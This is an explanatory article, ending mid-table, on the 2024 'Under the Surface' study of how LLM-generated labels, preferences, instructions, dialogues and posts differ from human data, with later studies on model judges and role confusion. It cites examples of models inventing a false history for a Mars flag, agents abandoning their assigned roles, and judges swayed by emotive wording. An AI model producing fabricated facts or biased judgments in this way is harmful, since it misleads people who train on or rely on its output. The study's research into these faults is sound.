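# "Under the Surface": the 2024 study by Das, Kang and colleagues of artifacts in LLM-generated data

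## The study, its five kinds of data and its two tests

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of human-written text. In the early 2020s, researchers and companies began using these models to make data. A model can label social-media posts as offensive or harmless, pick the better of two answers, write exercises for training another model, or supply text where human writing is scarce. People call the results synthetic, artificial or LLM-generated data. Whether such data can replace data from humans matters in practice to anyone who trains or tests a model.

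*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) compared five kinds of LLM-generated data with human data, then trained models on four of the five to see how the differences affected them. The seventeen authors, all at the University of Minnesota, concluded that generated data differs from human data in ways that benchmark scores don't show, and that some of these differences carry over into models trained on it.

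The authors posted *Under the Surface* on 26 January 2024 to arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before formal publication, and last revised it four days later. Minnesota NLP, the research group behind the work, cites only the preprint on its project page. The group's leader, Dongyeop Kang, still listed the paper as under review in *AI as Thinking Partners*, a research statement of March 2026.

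### Why people use generated data, and the claim in dispute

The most obvious reason to generate data with a language model is cost. Many models learn from examples labeled with the right answer, and paying people to label them is slow and expensive. Human judgments of quality are also expensive, and judges disagree. Any team will find it hard to write a broad, varied set of instructions, and text on a particular topic in a particular style may barely exist. A language model can produce all of this in hours.

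Quality did not seem to be a major obstacle either. Generated data had performed as well as human data on a range of benchmarks (standard tests with known answers), and earlier studies had found that readers struggle to tell machine prose from human prose. Das and colleagues accept the benchmark results but dispute how much they prove, and they call the general assertion that the two kinds of data match "superficial".

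Suppose three out of five people find a post offensive and two do not. Most benchmarks keep only the majority label, "offensive", and count it as correct. A model that always returns the majority label then gets a perfect accuracy score, but a dataset built from its output contains no minority labels, and the score doesn't reveal that they are missing.

Das and colleagues have a broader worry about a cycle they call the artificial data ecosystem. One model writes instructions, another answers them, a third judges the answers, and a developer trains the next model on those judgments, perhaps testing it on items that yet another model labelled. An oddity that enters at one step can pass to the next, and with fewer human contributions there is less to correct it. Other researchers had already shown that repeated training on model output can make models' output less varied and less accurate,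 a result known as model collapse. Das and colleagues present the ecosystem as a risk and don't run the whole cycle. Each of their training experiments covers a single step, from one set of data to one model.

### Five kinds of data

The study orders its data by how tightly the task constrains the output. Task labels are the most constrained, since a model picks them from a fixed list. In one item, annotators rate how many people believe "It is wrong to be racist to other people", on a five-point scale from almost no one to everyone. The human label is the second-lowest point, that people occasionally think this. A GPT model's label is two points higher, "common belief".

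Preference data records which of two texts a human or model judges to be better or a closer fit to a description. Asked which of two restaurant comments sounds more negative, people chose "Don't try this mango tango curry", while the model chose a complaint about a $24 charge at the door that ends "I was disappointed". Developers use such records to train a reward model to predict which output a judge would prefer. They then adjust a chatbot so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model. When the judges are people, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

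Each example in instruction data consists of a task, often some input, and an answer. In one model-written example, the task is to put each verb in the past tense, the input is "I am a programmer", and the answer is "I was a programmer". Further training on thousands of such examples, called instruction tuning, teaches a language model to carry out requests rather than just continue a text.

In simulated dialogue, a language model plays every participant. In one conversation from the study, an "AI Assistant" and a "Math Expert" try to make 24 from the numbers 6, 12, 1 and 1, using each once. The assistant proposes a calculation that comes to 36, the expert objects, and the assistant thanks the expert and offers (6 + 1 + 1) × (12 / 4). This equals 24 but uses a 4, which is not one of the given numbers. A correct solution is 12 + 6 × (1 + 1). The exchange reads like two people working through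 a problem, which is partly why such data is hard to check by eye.

Free-form text is the least constrained kind. In one example, a social media user suggests celebrating a singer's time in his band with "cute hashtags". The post is in lower case, has no punctuation and ends with "pls". When given this post and asked for something similar, GPT-4 writes a complete, properly capitalised sentence about using "adorable hashtags to express our love". Developers use generated text like this to enlarge small training sets.

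The ordering is rough. Preferences could as well have come first, since a choice between two sentences leaves a model fewer options than a five-point scale does. The spectrum is still useful, because the looser the output, the harder it is to define a match with human data. Unlike two labels, which either agree or don't, two social-media posts can differ in many ways, and somebody has to decide which differences matter.

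### What the two tests measure

Das and colleagues define an artifact as an anomaly in generated data, or any difference between it and the corresponding human data. This definition treats human data as the standard even when it is wrong. In the item about racism, many readers would agree with the model that "racism is wrong" is a common belief, but the difference still counts as an artifact. A long list of artifacts therefore shows that generated data differs from human data, but showing that it is worse requires a separate argument.

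"Under the Surface" distinguishes first-order from second-order effects. A first-order effect is a difference in the data itself, which the researchers find by comparing generated data with human data. A second-order effect appears in a model, or in a longer chain of processing, built with generated data instead of human data. To find one, they train the same kind of model once on each kind of data and compare how the two models behave.

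Neither test can replace the other. Generated posts might all be a little too formal, yet a classifier that only has to spot requests for help might still learn well from them. Or the data might look fine, but a model trained on it could still learn a shortcut that fails on human text. Anyone deciding whether to buy labels or generate them mostly wants to know about the second-order effect, but the first-order comparison takes much less work to run and may explain a failure that training reveals.

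Three research questions follow from this. How does generated data compare with human data, and what artifacts does it contain? Does a model perform worse when trained on generated data than on similar human data? Are the artifacts specific to one kind of data or common to all kinds?

| Kind of data | Where the generated data came from | Model trained for the second-order test |
|---|---|---|
| Task labels | New labels from five models, for texts in four existing datasets | RoBERTa, as a classifier |
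| Preferences | Two existing datasets, P2C and CoBBLEr | RoBERTa, as a reward model |
| Instructions | Four existing datasets, among them Self-Instruct and a cleaned version of Alpaca | Llama 2 |
| Simulated dialogue | Two existing datasets, CAMEL and Solo Performance Prompting | None |
| Free-form text | Four existing datasets that pair human and machine text | RoBERTa, as a classifier |

RoBERTa is a small language model from 2019 that researchers often adapt to classify text. The authors ran no second-order test on simulated dialogue because they thought the data was not yet understood well enough and wanted more basic analysis first.

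Das, Kang and colleagues used six methods for the first-order comparisons. They compared how often each answer or feature appears in human and generated data, counted label flips, where the label changes between the human and the machine version, and calculated correlations. They also read examples closely, had people check samples, and searched for specific anomalies such as role flipping, in which one simulated participant takes over the other's role. The methods varied with the kind of data, and close reading was the only one they used on all five kinds.

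This makes the third question hard to answer. Labels, dialogues and essays are not scored on a common measure, and the training experiments do not supply one because each uses its own model and metric. The authors grouped their results into themes, such as models coping badly with unfamiliar situations, and ran no separate experiment on the question. The grouping is sensible enough, but it is an interpretation of a dozen dissimilar findings.

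### The models and the limits of the design

Most of the generated data came from models released between 2020 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, and three smaller chat models, Vicuna, Koala and Baize, which academic groups had built on Meta's earlier LLaMA. As of late 2026, all of these models are several generations old, so their scores reflect the generated data of that time rather than what current models produce.

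Das and colleagues mainly used datasets that others had already published. They collected the task labels themselves, by telling five models to answer as a varied group of crowdworkers. Both preference datasets came from earlier work by Kang and members of his group. Reusing public data let a university lab study a wide range of data, and it means the artifacts were present in material that other people were training on. But the datasets differ in their models, prompts and filtering all at once, so when one looks worse than another, it is difficult to say which difference is responsible.

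The authors acknowledge most of this. They say that they chose breadth over depth, that their results are initial observations, and that these cover only a subset of what LLMs might produce. They also say that the human data they used for comparison may not be representative and that some of their checks depend on the evaluators' own judgment. This modest description fits the experiments better than their list of contributions does, which includes "comprehensive" stress tests and a "groundbreaking insight" into the strengths and weaknesses of LLM output.

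Two of the admitted gaps matter more than the rest. The experiments do not fully use the prompting methods available at the time, such as prompts tailored to the task or chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Some artifacts may therefore result from plain prompts and would shrink with better ones. The free-form example above may be one such case, since a prompt that asked for a careless, hurried post might have produced one.

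The team also did not test, for lack of computing power, whether larger training sets help as much when the data is generated as when it is human. In the instruction experiment, for example, every model trained on 10,000 samples, which is a fair way to compare quality sample for sample. But generated data is attractive mainly because it is cheap, and the study does not show whether someone with a fixed budget should choose a small human set or a generated set that may be many times larger.

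### Kang's position on generated data

Debarati Das led the project, and six core contributors, including Das, divided the five kinds of data between them. Kang, the principal investigator, set the research direction, gave feedback, and helped edit and structure the paper. Grammarly, Cisco, Cohere AI and 3M funded the work. Kang came to Minnesota in 2021 with an interest in what he calls human-centered AI. According to the University of Minnesota's *Dongyeop Kang Earns McKnight Land-Grant Professorship* (2026), he found it hard at first to persuade other researchers that the subject went beyond making models bigger.

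Kang, the study's senior author, sees both benefits and risks in generated data. In *Human-centric NLP in Era of Large Language Models*, a class lecture given three months after the preprint, Kang (2024) said synthetic data is "helpful but contains artifacts and biases". On the same slide, he called high-quality human data the key to his group's work on models that learn from human thinking. The following year, in *Cognitively-aligned AI for Experts, People, and Society*, Kang (2025) presented the potential of generated data (cheaper annotation, faster research) alongside its risks, and linked the artificial data ecosystem to over-reliance. "Under the Surface" likewise recommends human data where feasible, or else a hybrid, such as model output that people have annotated.

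By March 2026 Kang had turned from the data to how researchers evaluate it. He asks for tests that explicitly model the feedback loops between the models that generate data, the models that judge it and the models that train on it. He objects that researchers treat synthetic data and LLM judges as "neutral measurement instruments". This could mislead them if, for example, a judge gives higher scores to formal prose and a generator writes formal prose. A model trained on the generator's text would then score higher and higher, whether or not people liked what it wrote.

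In the same statement, Kang describes how his own group uses generated data. The researchers collect trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an AI agent working through a long task, and train new agents on them. From roughly 200,000 trajectories they select about 1,000, looking for ones that branch into alternatives, refine earlier attempts or fail in informative ways. Training on this small subset can beat some standard methods that rely on scale, such as generating many attempts and keeping the best. Kang attributes this to the data's quality and diversity, which he says matter more than volume.

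This kind of selection reconciles the practice with the warnings. Kang holds that AI tends to collapse people's many perspectives into a generalized "average", and in the 2024 lecture he told students that human disagreement is essential to inclusive AI. On this view, unselected model output will mostly resemble the average, and training on it passes that average to the next model. But he also suggested in the lecture that LLMs, having learned from so many people's writing, could serve as a "compressed database of diverse opinions". If he is right, a model has absorbed much of the variety that its ordinary output lacks, and the task is to elicit that variety and check it against what people really think.

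## Checking generated labels and preferences against human judgments

If a language model has absorbed many people's opinions, its labels should vary on questions that divide people. Das and colleagues checked this on four datasets that include every annotator's label, not just the majority label. Annotators for Social Chemistry estimated how many people hold a given moral view, and those for Sentiment rated how positive or negative a text is. Annotators for the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) decided whether a post is offensive, and those for the Gab Hate Corpus (GHC) decided whether a post from the social network Gab is hateful.

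### Five models as annotators

"Under the Surface" replaced the annotators with GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Vicuna, Koala and Baize. Each model was prompted to answer as a crowdworker whose opinion matches that of "a randomly chosen individual" from a group with varied backgrounds, politics and incomes. The prompt then gave the text and the label options and ended just before the answer, so the model only had to supply a number.

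A language model gives each possible answer to such a prompt a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two settings, temperature and top-p, control the pick. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely option even more likely. Top-p limits the pick to the most likely options, which are added in order until their probabilities total p. The team ran each model at five combinations of these settings, from a temperature of 0.3 with a top-p of 0.25 up to 1.0 for both.

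Das, Kang and colleagues used the results in two ways. The intra-model setup treats five runs of one model as five annotators. The inter-model setup treats the five models as five annotators, using the most common of each model's five labels.

The main measure is a match score, the share of labels that agree with the human majority label. The researchers also calculated this score for minority labels, compared how much the labels for each text varied, and counted label flips.

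### Majority and minority labels

GPT-3.5 matched the majority label most often and the minority label least often on all four datasets. "Under the Surface" concludes that the model's labels underrepresent minority opinion. The two results are partly linked, because one label cannot match both sides of a disagreement, so a model that agrees more with the majority will usually agree less with the minority. Random guessing would score well on minority agreement, since it would match the minority label half the time on a yes-or-no question.

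The comparison lacks a human baseline. If opinion on a post splits two to one, a new annotator should choose the minority label about a third of the time, and so should a model standing in for that annotator. Das and colleagues don't report how close any model came to such a rate.

The evidence on variation is more direct. GPT-3.5 mostly matched people's labels when they agreed with each other, but its five labels varied much less than theirs when they disagreed. "Under the Surface" prints eight texts on which people gave different labels and GPT-3.5 gave the same one five times. For the remark that "life is hard enough without being gay on top of it", the three annotators answered 0, 1 and 1 on a scale where 0 means not offensive, 1 maybe and 2 offensive. GPT-3.5 answered 2 every time, a harsher rating than any annotator gave. Another post has the Pope grovelling at the feet of Muslims.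 One annotator in three called it hateful, as did GPT-3.5 in all five runs.

The model's label matches the human majority label in four of the eight texts, a minority label in two, and no human label in the other two. All eight examples lack variation, but only four fit a bias toward the majority. Das, Kang and colleagues also read them as clear evidence of bias about age, gender, politics, race and religion. Eight hand-picked texts can't show how common a pattern is. The researchers also confuse two meanings of "minority", because an annotator who gives an unusual label need not belong to a minority group.

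The team's counts of label flips across whole datasets suggest that the models were often stricter than people. When the models changed a "not offensive" label in SBIC, they mostly changed it to "offensive" rather than "maybe". In GHC, many flips were from not hateful to hateful.

### Skew over a dataset and agreement on an item

Another set of numbers in the study complicates the claim of majority bias. For each dataset, Das, Kang and colleagues divided the count of the most common label by the count of the second most common, both for the human labels and for the labels from the inter-model setup.

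| Dataset | Texts | Human labels per text | Ratio, human labels | Ratio, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 791 | 5 | 1.90 | 3.45 |
| Sentiment | 1,407 | 4 | 1.69 | 1.38 |
| SBIC | 3,129 | 3 | 1.64 | 4.06 |
| GHC | 2,755 | 3 | 6.72 | 1.67 |

The model labels are more concentrated on one answer than the human labels in Social Chemistry and SBIC, but more evenly spread in Sentiment and GHC. GHC has only two labels, and its ratios imply that the rarer one makes up about 13% of the human labels and 37% of the models' labels.

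A ratio for a whole dataset also doesn't measure disagreement on individual texts. If five annotators split three to two on each of 100 posts, always with "not hateful" ahead, they produce 300 "not hateful" labels and 200 "hateful" ones, a ratio of 1.5. Five models that all call the same 60 posts not hateful and the other 40 hateful would produce the same ratio without ever disagreeing. A developer who compared only the overall distributions would think the two sets of labels equivalent.

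### One prompt at five settings

Running one prompt five times is a questionable substitute for using five annotators, because people disagree due to different experiences and values, while repeated runs differ only through random sampling. Two of the five settings also leave almost no room for variation. When a model chooses between two or three options, the most likely one has at least a third of the probability, so a top-p of 0.25 removes all the others.

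Suppose a model gives two labels probabilities of 60% and 40%, matching the split in the population. At a temperature of 0.3, the preferred label's probability rises to about 79%. If the software applies temperature first, as is common, that label alone then passes the top-p limit of 0.75, so the model always returns it. A third setting also returns it every time. Only the other two settings can produce a different label, so all five labels will agree about 37% of the time, compared with about 9% for five people drawn at random from the same population. This test would therefore have made even a model that matched public opinion perfectly look too uniform.

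Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested an alternative, partly on GHC posts. They asked models directly what proportion of annotators would say yes. For comparison, they also used sampling, asking ten times for the most likely human label and counting the answers. Across 120 matched settings, the stated proportion was closer to real human disagreement in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the measure, though sampling was usually better at finding the majority label. The sampling prompt asked for the most likely label, not the view of a random individual, so the study does not exactly repeat the 2024 experiment. Still, it is good evidence that repeated sampling misses much of what a model can report about disagreement.

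Even with better questions, the language models predicted disagreement less well than a much smaller model that Ni and colleagues had trained on human labels. On a random sample of GHC posts, the best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.46 for the language models and 0.55 for the smaller model. Reasoning models, which developers train on problems with one checkable answer, did worse than ordinary chat models where people were most divided. In a small sample of their outputs, the reasoning tended to rest on the assumption that every annotator would apply the guidelines in the same way.

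### Whether newer models reproduce disagreement

Much of the difficulty remains in more recent models, so the weakness of the 2023 models may not fully explain it. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 Reddit comments to four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and sampled each comment 40 times. They used this sampling only to estimate how a model spreads its probability, and stress that it and human disagreement are "conceptually distinct phenomena". The models' uncertainty correlated with human uncertainty at only 0.20 to 0.24. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's temperature from 0 to 1 reduced its distance from the human distribution only from 0.575 to 0.554, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

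Instruction tuning is a likely contributor. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, had 45 models predict how groups of people answer questions in 20 datasets. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people largely agree and worsened them on questions where people are divided. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, where 0 is no better than assuming every answer is equally popular and 100 is a perfect match.

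Models look much better at classifying political texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models and three human coders the same instructions for classifying texts from 14 published studies. All but the oldest model agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. The models also disagreed mostly on the texts that divided the coders. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they were not, on a scale from 0 (all models agree) to 0.5 (an even split).

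The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A political scientist's coder applies a written rule, while someone who reads an insult reports a reaction. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one study more clearly, agreement among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the earlier disagreement had come from a vague rule, so there was no need to preserve it. Disagreement about whether a joke is offensive is harder to remove with clearer instructions, and for many uses the data should record it.

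These results also support using several models, as in the inter-model setup, rather than rerunning one. But five models provide less information than five people would. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared a panel of 32 models with the full range of human labels on three tasks that involve drawing inferences from sentences. The panel came about as close to that range as 2.3 to 3.75 independent human labels per item would. Li, Yu and Li extrapolate that adding more models would hardly help, because the models share so many errors.

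For task labels, Das and colleagues advise developers to look beyond cost, speed and accuracy. They recommend comparing the overall distribution of labels and the variation on each text, and validating the labels against human data. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a similar formal check for anyone who wants to replace annotators with a model. In its stricter version, a model fails if its labels are much more consistent than people's, because it then "hides the variation among annotators".

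### Preferences and strong words

For preferences, Das and colleagues suspected that models choose between texts based on local cues, such as a single strong word, whereas people weigh the whole text.

The P2C dataset has 5,000 pairs of sentences, each with a human and a GPT-3 judgment of which sentence is more positive or more negative. To simulate a judge who looks only at words, the researchers scored words for how strongly they signal particular styles, including joy and politeness for positive sentiment and anger, disgust and rudeness for negative sentiment. For each style, they picked the sentence whose highest-scoring word had the higher score. They counted the sentence picked most consistently across styles as the heuristic's choice.

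GPT-3's preferences correlated with the heuristic's, but human preferences did not. The researchers then sorted the pairs into tenths by the gap between the two word scores. In the top tenth, where one sentence contains a much stronger word than the other, GPT-3 followed the heuristic closely. In the bottom tenth, GPT-3 and people hardly differed.

This is decent evidence that strong words swayed GPT-3, but not that people judged better. In one printed pair, the task was to pick the more negative sentence. The person chose "This place is **not** my #1 pick", while GPT-3 chose a sarcastic promise to return when "in the mood for being treated like crap". In another pair, the person chose "That place was good. I'll tell my enemy to go there" as the more positive sentence, although its second half suggests that the place was awful. GPT-3 called that pair a tie. Strong words are often strong evidence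 of sentiment, so a judge should take them into account.

### Preferences and reference answers

CoBBLEr has 50 questions, each with a reference answer and responses from 15 models. This gives 105 possible pairs of responses per question, or 5,250 in all. The heuristic for this dataset was entailment, meaning whether one statement follows from another. A RoBERTa model trained to detect entailment scored each sentence of a response against the reference, and the response with the highest score won.

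GPT-4's preferences correlated with this heuristic at 0.07, ChatGPT's at 0.06 and people's at 0.03. All three correlations are tiny. Even GPT-4's preferences share only about half of one percent of their variation with the heuristic (0.07 squared). The gap between the models and people is also hard to trust, because the 5,250 pairs come from only 50 questions and 15 models and are far from independent. The models' correlations were clearly higher in the tenth of pairs where the two responses differed most in how well they fit the reference, so if the models used this cue at all, they used it mainly when it was obvious.

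It is also debatable whether entailment is a superficial cue. The task was to choose the response that better fits the question and the reference, so a good judge ought to notice which response agrees with the reference. One question was whether Helen Keller ever read a novel by J. K. Rowling. According to the reference, she did not, because she died in 1968 and Rowling's first novel came out in 1997. One response gives the same reason and scored 0.92 for entailment. The other, which scored 0.00, also answers no, but argues that Keller could not have read the book because she was deaf and blind. GPT-4 and ChatGPT chose the first response. The human chose the second, although its reasoning is wrong, since Keller read widely in braille. Under the study's definition, the models' choice is still an artifact.

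The entailment scores are not reliable either. Another question is whether the occupants of Vellore Fort, in India, had to defend themselves from grizzly bears. The response that grizzly bears do not exist in India is correct and relevant, yet it scored 0.00. Such noise weakens the correlations for both people and models, so the low figures may understate how much both relied on the reference.

### Biases in newer judges

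A correlation can't separate the effect of a cue from the effect of the quality that usually comes with it. It is better to change only the cue and see whether the verdict changes. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, did this for position, length, emotional tone, fake citations and several other cues. They also sent each unaltered comparison twice to measure how often the verdict changed anyway, and subtracted that rate from the rate of change with the altered cue.

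Lukassen and colleagues tested two language models from 2024 and five from 2026 as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 2026 models hardly changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, although earlier judges were notorious for this bias. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, most of which are language models retrained to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. These are far cheaper, but all eight were biased. Emotional tone affected them most. When the researchers rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Sensitivity to emotional language didn't end with GPT-3, and here it clearly made the judgments worse.

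Model judges, too, match human ratings less closely when people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.43 across all responses, but only 0.28 on those people disputed most. A developer who trains a reward model on such ratings gets the least reliable guidance on questions where people's preferences differ.

For preference data, Das and colleagues advise first checking how a model's preferences differ from people's, then writing detailed prompts that steer the model away from conspicuous words. The newer tests support the checking more than the prompting. Lukassen and colleagues used a prompt that told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, but all eight decision models still changed some verdicts when the order changed.

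## Checking generated instructions, dialogues and prose

Researchers can check a generated label or preference against a human one for the same item. Most generated instructions have no human counterpart, so Das and colleagues read a sample of them and counted the mistakes.

### Errors in instructions

The team took 200 random examples from each of four generated datasets: Unnatural Instructions, Self-Instruct, Cleaned Alpaca and GPT-4-LLM. They marked each of the 800 tasks as closed if it had a specific, objective answer, or open if it was creative, exploratory or a matter of opinion. They also recorded any errors. Three of the error types came from earlier work on Unnatural Instructions and Self-Instruct. The team added "inconsistent output" for answers that don't fit the instruction.

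| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Incomprehensible instruction | The task is to describe the figure in a photo, but there is no photo. |
| Inconsistent input | The task is to find sentences that refute a statement, but the input contains only the statement. |
| Inconsistent output | The task is to list neighbouring countries, one per line. The answer is "(a)". |
| Incorrect output | The task is to decide whether some keys could have sat on top of a car while their owners swam. The answer is "No". |

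The types overlap. One Self-Instruct task is to design a flag for Mars with at least one Martian symbol. The answer describes a red, white and blue flag and gives a made-up history in which the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1960. The annotators labeled this as inconsistent output, but the made-up history seems worse to train a model on than the inconsistency.

Closed tasks had more errors than open ones, which led Das and colleagues to worry that models trained on such data would be weak on factual questions. Some of the gap may exist because annotators can easily identify a wrong sum as an error but have few grounds for marking a dull poem as one. The team annotated only generated data. People also make mistakes when they write instructions, so the counts don't show whether human-written sets would have had fewer errors.

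An exact error rate is hard to get from the text. The figure of "close to 50%" for Unnatural Instructions and Self-Instruct in the summary of findings comes from the creators of the two datasets. According to the discussion section, a review of "over 500" instructions found more than 100 errors, but the number in the methods section is 800. If half of the 400 examples from those two datasets had contained errors, they alone would have supplied about 200. "More than 100" doesn't rule this out, but it would be an odd way to describe a total that high.

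The discussion also says that the team found "not a single instance" of a model acknowledging uncertainty about the correct output. Some of the printed examples seem to conflict with this. In the photo task, the model apologised, explained that it could not view photos and asked for a description. In the refutation task, it declined to answer because the input gave it no sentences to choose from. Both are sensible replies to a faulty task. A Self-Instruct answer also reads "I don't know", but the task was to describe being unable to answer a question, so the answer doesn't show that the model was uncertain.

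A narrower version of the claim holds. The models sometimes responded that they could not do a task, but the team found no model that expressed doubt about its answer to a task it could attempt. Training on examples of refusal might teach a model to notice that a photo is missing without teaching it to hedge about a date it may have wrong.

Das and colleagues recommend inspecting instruction data for errors, cleaning it automatically, generating more varied tasks and accounting for the difference between open and closed tasks. The last recommendation helps anyone with a limited budget for checking, because closed tasks are more likely to be wrong and easier to verify.

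### Role flipping

Simulated dialogue can go wrong even when each message reads well. In CAMEL, a dataset of 25,000 conversations, one GPT-3.5 agent plays a user who gives instructions and another plays an assistant who carries them out. In one conversation, the user, an accountant, tells the assistant, an actor, to enter some expenses into accounting software, and the actor agrees. The accountant then apologises for an error in the earlier messages and asks to hear the last instruction again. When the actor repeats it, the accountant replies, "I will enter all the expenses", and takes over the assistant's job.

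Das and colleagues found role flips by searching for marker words. The agents were supposed to begin instructions with "Instruction:" and answers with "Solution:", so a user message with "Solution:" counts as a flip, as does an assistant message with "Instruction:". A message with both markers does not count as a flip, and one with neither counts as an interruption, which is often an apology or empty praise. The search takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it misses an assistant that starts giving orders without writing "Instruction:". The true rate of role flipping could well be higher than reported.

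Flips occurred in 2.94% of conversations, always on the user's side. About 26% of conversations had an interruption, and 8.22% of these had a flip, which implies that only about 1.1% of the rest did. When a conversation had both, the interruption came first 88.8% of the time. This fits the explanation in "Under the Surface" that a confusing reply from the assistant triggers the flip, but interruptions and flips could also share a cause, such as a task that the pair has already finished.

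Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, against 14.4 for the whole dataset. Longer conversations have more chances to flip, so this difference alone doesn't show that the risk grows as a conversation goes on. The timing of the flips suggests that it does. If every message carried the same risk, roughly 40% of flips would fall within the first six messages, but the team rarely saw any there.

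Das and colleagues also found that flipping varied up to tenfold with the user's occupation, and that neither conversation length nor perplexity (how predictable the text is to a language model) explained the difference. Each occupation had 500 conversations, so a typical occupation would have about 15 flips. With such small counts and dozens of occupations, the gap between the highest and lowest rates will be partly due to chance.

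### Role confusion in newer agents

Role confusion also occurs in models newer than GPT-3.5. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each agent had private goals and saw only the other's messages. In one exchange, a customer agent started talking like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel agent accepted.

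GPT-4o checked whether either agent had abandoned its role in each completed conversation. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 91.1% of the cases they checked. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost its role in 64% to 73% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%, depending on the type of sale. These rates aren't comparable with the 2.94% for CAMEL, because a model that assesses meaning will catch cases that a search for marker words misses. But the pattern is similar, with the customer agent more prone to fail than the seller and the failure beginning around the seventh or eighth turn on average.

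About 93% of the negotiations ended in a deal, and the researchers looked for role confusion only among these. A developer who keeps every conversation that completes its task would therefore also keep the ones with role confusion.

Reasoning before each reply hardly helped, with a rate of 32.8% against 37.7% without it. Telling the agent that it represented only the customer helped modestly. Making the agents state their role in every reply worked better, cutting the rate to 9% in the GPT and Claude models that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this way.

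It is not settled why the model playing the user or customer loses its role more readily, but *SPASM* (2026), which is about generating dialogues between models, offers some hypotheses. Developers train chat models to be helpful assistants, so a model playing a client tends to slip back into giving advice. Each model also bases its next message on what the other has written, so a small slip can grow until both sound alike. A model may also treat its partner's messages as text to continue. Training as an assistant would explain why the accountant and the hotel guest lost their roles more readily than their partners.

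The topic of a conversation matters as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports on conversations in which GPT-5 played the user and Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, played the assistant. Measurements of Qwen's internal activity showed that it stayed close to its usual assistant character when the topic was coding or writing, and moved furthest away in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

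People who build training data now try to design dialogues that prevent role confusion. *ISE* (2026) describes a simulated user that confirms the agent's last action and then makes a single new request, rather than restating the whole task at every turn. The agent's commands run on a real operating system, so the dialogue records their real results rather than results generated by a model.

### Digression in logic puzzles

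Das and colleagues also looked for digression in 200 conversations from Solo Performance Prompting, in which an assistant and invented experts work on a logic puzzle. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each conversation contained statements that did not help to solve the puzzle, and found some in 66. These conversations reached the right answer 53.0% of the time (35 of 66), compared with 72.4% (97 of 134) for the rest. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

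"Under the Surface" says that digression harmed performance. But when GPT-4 sorted the digressions by type, one category was "Misleading or Incorrect Reasoning". If the judge counts a wrong deduction as a digression, digression will correlate with wrong answers even when the dialogue stays on topic. Hard puzzles might also produce both more talk and more mistakes.

One of the printed examples shows the difficulty. Four people live in a row of houses numbered 1 to 4, each with a different flower and a different instrument. The question is which house has the tulips, and there are four clues:

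- The flutist lives in house 2.
- The tulips are directly to the left of the guitarist.
- The lilies are directly to the left of the carnations.
- There is one house between the flutist and the pianist.

The pianist must live in house 4, because no other house has exactly one house between it and house 2. That leaves houses 1 and 3 for the guitarist, who must live in house 3 because the tulips are next door on the left. The tulips are therefore in house 2. The lilies and carnations then go in houses 3 and 4, which leaves the daffodils for house 1.

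In the generated conversation, the detective says that the pianist must live in house 4 or house 1, although house 1 is right next to the flutist. The florist then rules out house 1 for the tulips, jumps to house 3 without considering house 2, and puts the guitarist in house 4. The final answer is 3. Earlier, the florist had listed the four flowers and the musician had listed the four instruments. GPT-4 flagged these two remarks as digression, and they did add nothing, but they didn't cause the error.

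In the other printed puzzle, the conversation reaches the correct answer, house 4, through contradictory reasoning. The assistant places a horse owner in the cat lover's house and two different bouquets in house 4. GPT-4 flagged three harmless remarks but missed the contradiction. One of those remarks was the detective's attempt to verify the solution, where a more careful solver would have caught the problem. A better test of the paper's claim would be to delete the flagged remarks and have the model finish the conversation again.

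The comparison with people is weaker still, because the experiment includes only machine-written dialogue. "Under the Surface" contrasts the agents' digressions with human ones, which it says help to build a team and solve problems. For the experiment, GPT-4 sorted the same 200 machine-written conversations into 80 that seemed human-like and 120 that seemed agent-like. Digression was about equally common in both groups, at 35% and 32%. In the agent-like group it was mostly irrelevant talk, while the human-like group had a more even mix of types.

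For simulations, Das and colleagues advise having people check the data for these faults rather than trusting it. This is reasonable for role flipping, which is easy to recognise once pointed out. It may not be enough for subtler faults. Human annotators had struggled to see the differences, so the researchers used GPT-4 for the sorting.

### The style of generated posts

For prose, the researchers could compare human texts with generated counterparts. In the Workers dataset, GPT-4 received a human post from social media and its label, such as "positive" or "fun", and wrote a similar post with the same label. Das and colleagues ran both posts through classifiers, models that detect features such as formality, emotion and irony. The table gives the percentage of texts with each feature, first for Workers and then for all three datasets examined this way.

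| Feature | Posts, GPT-4 | Posts, human | All datasets, machine | All datasets, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 91.1 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 83.8 |
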